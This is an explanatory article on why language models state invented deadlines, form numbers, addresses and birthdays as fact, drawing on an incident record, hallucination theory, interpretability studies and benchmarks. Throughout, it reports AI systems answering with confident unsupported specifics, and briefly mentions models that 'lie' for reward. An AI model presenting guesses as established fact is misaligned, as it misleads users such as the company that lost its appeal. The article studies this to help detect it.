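# Confabulated specifics in language-model answers: why invented deadlines and rules look authoritative and how to detect them

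## What a confabulated specific is

A confabulated specific is an exact detail, such as a date, fee, form or address, that a large language model states as established fact when nothing in its training or the material it was given supports it. Large language models are the programs that generate the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of the questions people ask them are about practical matters such as tax, benefits, visas or courts, where an answer is often useful only if it is exact. A confabulated specific is one kind of what most people call a hallucination, which is any plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported.

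Inland Fireworks, a company in Parkes, New South Wales, lost its chance to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of its imported fireworks after ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address. The state's workplace safety regulator had seized the fireworks under notices, and the company asked ChatGPT how to lodge an application against them with the state's Industrial Relations Commission. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, the address ChatGPT provided did not exist. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline and got no notice that delivery had failed. Commissioner Julian Arndt declined to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, and called the episode "a fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk" of relying on a chatbot without enough checking. The company loses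 the fireworks and faces an estimated bill of more than $100,000 for destroying them. The commission's contact details were easy to find, since the Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales' *Annual Report 2025* includes its website and an email address.

Bureau of AI does not explain where the address came from. ChatGPT may have invented it, reproduced an old address that the commission no longer used, or garbled the right one by a letter or two. The result for Inland Fireworks was the same in each case, but the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent or catch such errors, because a method that detects guessing will miss an old address that the model has learned well.

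### The definition and a running example

A confabulated specific is an exact detail that has no support in either the text a model learned from or the material available to it when it answers, such as the user's question, an attached letter or web search results. The detail is confabulated even if it happens to be true. For example, a model that has never encountered a certain deadline and answers "28 days" will sometimes be right by luck, because 28 days is a common period.

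Suppose a housing board refuses a tenant's request for a transfer. The tenant asks a chatbot how to challenge the refusal, and it replies, "appeal within 28 days of the date on the letter, on form HB-7". If the model's training data contained nothing about this board's appeals and the tenant attached no documents, both the 28 days and the form number are confabulated specifics.

The answer reads like a procedural rule, which sets out who must do what in an official process, by when, in what form, and above what limit. For an appeal, six parts of such a rule matter, more than the answer's thirteen words suggest.

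| Field | What the answer gives | What the real rule might be |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Nothing; the tenant will assume the board | An independent tribunal hears appeals |
| Triggering event | The date on the letter | The day the letter arrives |
| Length | 28 days | 14 days, or one month |
| Way of counting days | Nothing; the tenant will assume calendar days | Working days only |
| Form or channel | Form HB-7 | An online portal, or any signed letter |
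| Exceptions and date in force | Nothing | Late appeals allowed for illness; a new limit for letters sent after 1 January |

Each field can be wrong while the others are right. If the letter is dated 1 March and arrives on 5 March, a 28-day limit ends on 29 March when counted from the date on the letter and on 2 April when counted from arrival, while a limit of 28 working days runs well into April. The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because a tenant who believes the limit is shorter than it is has to hurry, while one who believes it is longer loses the appeal. The model has asserted nothing in the blank fields and so has confabulated nothing there, but the tenant still has to fill them in and will mostly do so without noticing.

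### Four errors that look the same

The tenant's answer would be outdated rather than confabulated if the board had allowed 28 days until last year, then cut the limit to 14, and the model had learned "28 days" from the older pages. The detail would then have support in text that was once correct. The distinction from confabulation is not always clear. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) lists missing current information, in models whose training data stop at a certain date, among the causes of confabulation. That fits when the model has no value for the new rule and produces one, but less well when it repeats an old value that it learned properly.

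The 28 days may instead come from a rule in another jurisdiction, such as one set by the housing board in the next county or by a national scheme that does not cover this tenant. The rule is real and in force, but it applies to other people. A similar error appeared in an Australian workers compensation appeal, which the law firm Carter Newell's *The Chatbot Made Me Do It* describes as a case of undisclosed AI use. Sentinel, the appellant, relied on section 13 of the federal Insurance Contracts Act 1984. The section exists, but the Act does not apply to workers compensation insurance contracts.

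Sentinel's filing also had examples of misread sources. Sentinel cited a provision on the admissibility of injured workers' statements as if it gave an employer standing to appeal, and used a rule about serving documents on joined parties in much the same way. In the tenant's case, the board might promise on its website to *reply* to appeals within 28 days, and the model might present this as the tenant's own time limit. The number would be a confabulated specific if it appeared neither on the page nor in any other source the model could have drawn on. Some errors are hard to classify. Sentinel dated a real 2023 decision to 2022, though its statement of the legal principle was, in words that Carter Newell quotes, "more or less correct". A model may have filled in that year or a person may have mistyped it, and we can't tell which from the filing alone.

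The last look-alike is a false premise that the model accepts from the user. The tenant may ask, "Which form do I use for the 28-day appeal?", when no 28-day appeal exists, and the model may answer as if it did. Many people make the same kind of mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls the equivalent error in models a "semantic illusion" and separates it from confabulation because the relevant information was available. One answer can contain both errors. If the model accepts the 28-day limit and adds, without support, that the form is HB-7, the limit is a false premise from the user and the form number is a confabulated specific.

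### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) traces false content to this design. The output approximates the statistical distribution of the training data, and the same next-token prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements.

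When the tenant's answer has reached "appeal within", the model might give "28" a probability of 0.4, "30" a probability of 0.3, "14" a probability of 0.2 and "21" a probability of 0.1 (these figures are made up). If the model samples "28", that number becomes part of the text, and every later token has to fit with it. The answer doesn't show the probabilities, so the tenant sees the same confident sentence whether the model gave "28" a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

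The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of existing text, such as websites, books and computer code. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After pretraining, the model has only these parameters, which can reproduce a good deal of the text, sometimes word for word. They don't hold a separate record for each subject, so the model can't look up the housing board and find that the record is empty.

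A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the tenant's question, it might continue with three more questions from other tenants, as pages on advice forums often do. Post-training turns it into something like an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward those that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Much of a chatbot's helpful, competent tone comes from this stage, as does any tendency towards abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. "I don't know this board's time limit" is one more possible continuation, and the model produces it only if training has made it likely enough relative to "28".

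Many chatbots can also search the web. The search software adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input, so the next-token probabilities depend on that text as well. If one of the pages states the board's rule, that page can support the answer even if pretraining did not.

### Confabulation, hallucination and bullshit

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) sums up the clinical sense as "honest lying", in which a person believes a false memory, usually after brain damage. Clinicians call it provoked confabulation when a question sets it off. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows the idea to collect invented answers from people, by asking them questions they don't know the answer to and having them answer anyway. One question was about the contribution rules for a Roth IRA, a type of American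 retirement account. The answer included two made-up rules, a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65, but every term in it came from financial regulation. The paper finds that when people invent answers about regulations and procedures, they get the facts wrong but keep the official register, and Form HB-7 fits the same pattern.

"Hallucination" is the older term in computing and still the more common one. Critics have steadily objected to it, mostly because only a creature with senses can hallucinate. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) argues that language models have no consciousness or subjective experience, so the term misleads anyone who takes it literally. Those who prefer "confabulation" say that it doesn't suggest perception, is kinder to people with mental disorders and implies no malice. *Confabulation* (2024) reports these arguments, but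 also calls both words anthropomorphizing analogies from psychiatry and notes that researchers often use them interchangeably.

NIST uses the term "confabulation" in its profile of generative AI risks, and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to machines. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", which is the name of a disorder of human memory. NIST's broad definition covers any false content that a system presents confidently, such as an outdated deadline, as well as output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts what the system said earlier in the same exchange.

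Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at Oxford use the word much more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draw. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. They distinguish confabulations from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned from bad data, where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or where its reasoning fails systematically. They do so because "hallucination" has come to cover almost every way of being wrong, and there is no reason to expect one mechanism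 behind them all, as their research group, OATML, explains in a companion post of the same title (2024).

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defines the same word in nearly the opposite way, as an error that persists whatever one changes when running the model. The two uses still overlap, since both can describe a model that lacks the knowledge it needs. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four time limits, the tenant who asks repeatedly will see the limit change. If it instead puts 0.98 on "28", only because many other bodies use that period, the tenant will get "28 days" nearly every time, but the answer will have no more support than before. A definition based on support counts both answers as confabulated specifics, while one based on arbitrariness counts only the answer that changes.

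In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which shares its title with a Language Log post, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a ruder word, "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing: he appears to be telling people how things are but has no interest in the truth. Unlike a liar, he need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them. Hicks and his co-authors argue that the word suits programs that cannot care about truth and are designed to produce text that looks as if it could be true. They also think the choice of word matters because policymakers and the public get their idea of a new technology from such descriptions.

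Calling a model's answer bullshit in Frankfurt's sense attributes a lot of mind to a program, because Frankfurt's bullshitter has a purpose and hides it. The label also describes how a model produces all of its text, including true answers. If the board's real limit were 28 days and the model had learned it from a hundred pages, the answer would be bullshit in this sense as much as a guess would be, and the tenant needs a word that distinguishes the two.

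## Why next-word training leaves exact values to guesswork

Pretraining teaches a model what a deadline looks like much more reliably than it teaches any particular deadline. In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are real dates in the requested format, but they are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

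Kalai and his co-authors Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang have a mathematical theory of why this happens. *Nature* published the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Three of the four work or have worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Part of their argument is about scoring that rewards guesses after pretraining, and the part about pretraining explains where the wrong dates come from.

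### Using a model to sort statements

A language model can sort statements into valid ones and errors, as well as write them. Vempala explains the method in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise.

The theory then imagines a test for this sorter. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are random picks from all the plausible errors. If there are E possible errors, the threshold is 1/E. For any model whatever, the authors prove that

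error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is how often the sorter gets a test item wrong. V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures one kind of miscalibration. If the last two terms are small, a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will write errors at least twice as often as it missorts test items.

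The factor of two is easiest to see when the sorter accepts an error as valid. This happens only when the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E. On the test, the same error has a weight of only 1/(2E), because all E errors share half of the test equally. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting.

The sorter can also reject valid statements because the model gives each of them too little probability. Suppose these statements make up 30% of the training source, and hence 15% of the test. About 30% of a calibrated model's output also consists of low-probability statements. Very little of that 30% can be valid, because there are only V valid statements and each low-probability one makes up at most 1/E of the output, for a total of at most V/E. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

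The first correction term, V/E, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second, δ, is the gap between the share of the training source that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Keeping δ small is a modest requirement, similar to requiring a weather forecaster to predict rain about as often as it rains. A model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

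Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were not close to zero, one could reduce this penalty by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and then rescaling everything to add up to one. Training ought to find such a simple improvement. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but this is consistent with the theorem only because its output looks nothing like the training text, which makes its δ very large.

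### Birthdays and singletons

A good model learns to write "Greetings" rather than "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern separates right birthdays from wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about the paper, compares this to sorting pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has millions of labelled photos. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, the program would always make mistakes, however advanced it was.

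For their second theorem the authors define a world of such arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which is a random pick from a list of equally likely options and has nothing to do with the answers to other questions. "I don't know" is also a valid reply. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any model that learns from these data satisfies

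error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The link between facts mentioned only once and errors comes from an old method for estimating the "missing mass", the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be one not yet in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who was reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

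Suppose a sample of ten birthday notices has five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two private people. If you remove one notice at random and look for the same person among the other nine, you will fail only if the notice was about one of the private people, which happens 20% of the time. The next notice is in much the same position as the one you removed, so the chance that it is about somebody new is also about 20%. This method works fairly well on real text. *Forking* (2026) compares a version of it with how often a familiar run of two or three tokens ends in a way that never appeared in the training data, and the estimate is 86% to 94% of the measured rate.

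The two private people are evidence of how many other people the model has never read about, and whose birthdays it therefore has to guess. The theorem does not predict that the model will get the two people's own birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised both.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the fact that if the training data never answer a question, the trained model cannot depend on the answer. One can therefore treat the birthday as if it were chosen after training. However the sorter has already classified the possible dates, it will do no better on average than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate is then at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of two from the first theorem raises the bound on the model's error rate to about the full missing mass.

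Kalai and colleagues give the example of training data in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples, the minimum is closer to 19%, because 2/E subtracts about half a percentage point with 364 wrong dates and the term in N subtracts another half. The term in N shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, and with 100,000 there is none. Birthdays are common enough on the web that this correction matters little, but time limits for housing appeals may not be.

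One model nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains exactly as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an option at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most the singleton rate × E/(E + 1), plus 13/√N. The fraction E/(E + 1) accounts for random guesses that turn out to be right, as one in 365 does for birthdays.

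The singleton bound first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They called singletons "monofacts", and their version included neither prompts nor abstentions. Their example was a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly, because people often write such sentences. A program that uses the same probabilities to write new sentences will make false claims about what people ate. Kalai and Vempala contrasted these arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule, even if the two numbers never appeared together in its training data.

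### Learning "within N days" without learning N

A procedural rule combines common wording with a specific value. The wording "within N days of the date on the letter" recurs on the websites of courts, insurers, tax offices and universities, and a model learns it about as well as it learns grammar. The value of N for one housing board in one year may appear on only one page of the training data, or on none. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training text, as Kalai and Vempala note, so several copies of the board's leaflet may end up as one. More text doesn't necessarily help, because in many collections the share of things that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

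Suppose the plausible limits are 7, 14, 21, 28, 30, 60 and 90 days. A blind guess is right one time in seven. The theorem's lower bound is weak for such a short list. It subtracts 2/E, where E is the number of wrong values and 2 is the number of valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". With six wrong values, 2/E is a third, so if the singleton rate is 20%, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The next table applies the same calculation to other details, leaving out the terms for sample size and calibration.

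| Detail | Plausible values | Chance that a blind guess is right | Guaranteed error rate at 20% singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the time limit | 7 | 14% | None |
| Length, triggering event (2 options) and way of counting days (2 options) together | 28 | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| Birthday | 365 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Form number with any two letters and one digit | 6,760 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

A model can do badly even when the lower bound on its error rate is weak. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions in which abstaining is not a valid reply. If there are seven options and the model can't tell them apart, its error rate is at least 6/7, as common sense suggests. The bound for the length of the time limit is weak only because its theorem has to allow for abstention and luck.

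Counting errors understates how often a model invents things, because some guesses are right by luck. Both theorems concern errors, but a confabulated specific is any detail without support, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model has never read about the boards behind 20% of the questions it gets, and it guesses on all of those questions. About 17% of its answers will be wrong and about 3% will be right by accident. A tester who compares the answers with the real rules will find only the 17%. A tenant who gets one of the lucky answers may trust the next one more, even though a lucky guess is no evidence that the model knows the rules.

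Real guesses are right more often than one time in seven because some time limits are more common than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, criticise Kalai and Vempala for treating all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. They are writing about scientific discovery, where chemistry makes some untested formulas much more promising than others, but time limits also differ in likelihood, with 28 days more likely than 23. Suppose the made-up probabilities from the tenant's answer (0.4 for 28 days, 0.3 for 30, 0.2 for 14 and 0.1 for 21) match how common each limit is among similar boards. A model that draws at random from them will be right 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), and one that always gives the most likely value will be right 40% of the time.

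The model has no such help with "Form HB-7". Even if it correctly guesses that the board's forms begin with "HB", it still has to guess the digit, and the board may not number its forms at all. If the whole answer is invented, checking the form number is therefore much more likely to reveal the invention than checking the 28 days.

### What the theory leaves out

The theorems assume ideal pretraining, in which the text contains no errors, each fact has a single wording, and people ask the same sort of questions as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail, which seems right. Real training text contains mistakes and superseded rules, and a worried tenant doesn't phrase questions the way a sample dialogue does.

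A model that isn't calibrated can have an error rate below the singleton rate. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, an older model, show a close match between probability and accuracy after pretraining and a much poorer one after post-training. They come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala point out that this is not quite the calibration in their theorem. Still, the tenant's chatbot has been through post-training, so δ may be large, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about its error rate. The theory explains where the guesses come from, but not how many remain in a finished product.

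Adding more "I don't know" to the training text probably wouldn't fix pretraining, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as that text does, and people who don't know a deadline mostly don't write about it. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to end a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions.

The singleton explanation does not easily account for invented references. Researchers want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers. Few titles should be singletons, so the theorem does not predict many errors. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala had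 earlier pointed to limited capacity, because the same parameters must hold much besides titles.

Both suggestions are plausible, but neither paper tests them on references. Extra errors wouldn't contradict the theorem either, because it only sets a minimum. The paper that proves the theorem gives a better example of poor representation. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1 and counting follows a simple rule. The model receives the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

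The references suggest that the tenant could get a wrong time limit even if the correct one appears on twenty pages. That much repetition should avoid the singleton problem, but the model may still garble the limit or confuse it with a similar board's.

### Tests of the singleton relation

Outsiders can't easily count how many deadlines appear exactly once in a commercial model's training data, because that data is rarely available. Researchers have instead trained models on small collections of facts in which they control the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once.

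Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%, half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. The numbers varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the relation as qualitative, so a singleton rate of 20% doesn't predict a 20% error rate.

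They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on synthetic biographies. Lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination. They also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. At a singleton rate of about 28%, this cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by roughly 40% without reducing its accuracy when asked for particular facts. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration allows a lower hallucination rate. But in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

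These results support the theory, but the models are tiny by current standards and the facts are very tidy. The paper also lists two reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", who are evidently Kalai and Vempala themselves.

Uzunoglu and colleagues gave bigger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, harder tasks. The models had to propose a chemical formula with given properties or an edit to a DNA sequence that would have a given effect. When the training set had more singletons, the models produced more correct answers that were not in their training data. Hallucinations also rose in a further test of gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same database snapshot as its training data. Both increases come from the same tendency to go beyond the training data. Running through the second-stage training data three or five times eliminated the gain in correct answers and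 made calibration error grow with the singleton rate. A correct guess in chemistry can be a discovery, but a correct guess about an appeal deadline is worth much less because the board already knows the answer and the tenant could have looked it up.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers only calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce errors by giving up some calibration.

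In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that every computable language model hallucinates in some possible world. Their proof uses a table with a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each possible question. Moving down the diagonal, they define the correct answer to each column's question as something other than what that row's model replies. Under these definitions, every model in the table is wrong at least once. In a variant of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

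The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the definitions. Each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. The proof also chooses the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, whereas housing boards don't set their rules to defeat models. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, adds that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many questions to get wrong. Suzuki and colleagues, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accept that models fail on infinitely many inputs, but show that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the chance of meeting one as small as one likes. This is less reassuring for the tenant, because the good data would have to include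 this particular board's rules.

Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. A program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated, as their theorem requires, but that wouldn't bother its users. In its post, OpenAI draws the same conclusion for language models in general, since they can abstain when uncertain. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero.

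Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They prove that any model with some chance of producing a statement from outside its training data will, with high probability, also have some chance of producing a false one, whether or not it is calibrated. If the model spreads its guesses across many unseen statements, most of them will be false, and if it always guesses the same one, that statement is almost certainly false. Within their framework, a model is sure to avoid hallucination only if it never produces a statement from outside its training data.

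Bowen Xu thinks this gives up too much, because a system given that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1, and a system that abstains on everything outside its records is just a search program. The objection is good for arithmetic but weak for deadlines, because a model can't work out this board's time limit from other boards' limits. By abstaining on the number, it gives up only its lucky guesses. It can still use the general form of such rules to tell the tenant that there is probably a time limit and that the refusal letter may state it. To do that, the model has to respond differently to a board whose limit it has learned and a board it has never read about, even though "28" may be the most likely next word for both.

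## How a model fails to register that it does not know

Language models respond differently to names that appear often in their training data than to names that don't. This difference helps determine whether a chatbot answers or abstains, but it depends mostly on the name rather than the fact being asked for. Training data can mention a housing board hundreds of times without ever giving the board's time limit for appeals.

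The evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model as it processes text. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that appear when the text has some property, such as mentioning a sport. They then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the answer changes.

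### Familiar names and the default refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the company. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude declines to answer because it has no information about him. If the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, it answers. In a result that they call counter-intuitive, Anthropic's researchers found that refusing is the default:

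1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards saying that it lacks information. An unfamiliar name strengthens them.
2. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.
3. If the name is familiar but the fact is missing, the "known entity" features may suppress the refusal anyway. Next-token prediction then fills the gap with something plausible.

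The researchers could produce the third case artificially by activating the "known answer" features, which made Claude say fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same kind of error also happens without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. The "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude declined to answer. This may explain some of the invented references that the singleton theory doesn't account for, since the author's name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

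The account is incomplete. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their usual strength to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Anthropic also says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other in all four categories. The best "unknown" feature activated on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men".

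Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent a birth date, 1 August 1994, for a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models the team tested.

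The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In its later layers, components called attention heads copy information about the name to the position where the answer will begin. The "unknown" feature makes these heads draw less on the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the model before post-training, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing familiarity signal.

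Their definition of "known" shows where the mechanism can go wrong. A model that has learned a board's address and phone number would count as knowing the board, even if it had not learned the time limit. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that extends the tests beyond English, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic, and that strengthening or weakening the familiarity features still affects this wrong answer.

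*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) separates familiarity from correctness more systematically. It tested four Polish models on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 made-up ones. Even in the smallest model, simple statistics of the activations distinguished famous names from made-up ones almost perfectly before the model had written a word. Yet under a strict standard, which also failed some answers for being cut off, the smallest model was fully correct about none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest about 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33.

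The models almost never abstained. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers, 840 of them about athletes who don't exist, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The activations showed clearly that a name was unfamiliar, but the models answered anyway, presumably because their post-training had not taught them to do anything else.

### Little-known names and made-up ones

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests long answers with citations, but it includes a smaller experiment that used 350 short questions to compare little-known things with things that don't exist. In art and research, half of the questions were about real but niche items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half used the same templates to ask about invented artworks and papers. The real works included *Surface 6* by Abir Karmakar, and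 the invented ones included *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte.

The models abstained more on the invented items and hallucinated more on the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that niche items, unlike invented ones, leave a few traces in the training data, which puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where a guess has some chance of being right. This fits the familiar-name mechanism, although the team did not look inside the models to check. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 abstain significantly more, especially on niche items, but DeepSeek's models trended the other way.

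Models don't always spot made-up names so easily. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 such names, including "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text, then asked 21 models about the rest. Most of the models were small, and none were recent. They counted any answer that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates of four models on made-up events, creative works and places.

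| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b rarely affirmed that a made-up thing existed, but it answered more than half of the questions about when the thing happened. Asking when something happened presupposes that it happened, and the model mostly answers as if it did. A tenant who asks "What is the deadline for my appeal?" also presupposes that a deadline exists. Llama's low rates partly reflect general caution, since the models that abstained most on made-up names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones.

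Even an answer that abstains can contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found false or invented claims about related subjects in 11 of them.

They propose made-up names as a stand-in for rare ones because abstention rates on the two rise and fall together across models and question types, with a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 between made-up and common names. This is compatible with the gap that Fan and colleagues found, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level of either rate. Suppose one model abstains on 80% of made-up names and 50% of rare ones, and another on 40% and 10%. The two rates are perfectly correlated, but both models guess more often on the rare names.

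Software is a harder test because a fictional package can have an ordinary name. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 flawed programming requests. The models caught the problem 86% of the time when a request misspelled the name of a real package, but they wrote the code 94% of the time when it gave the correctly spelled name of a fictional package for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

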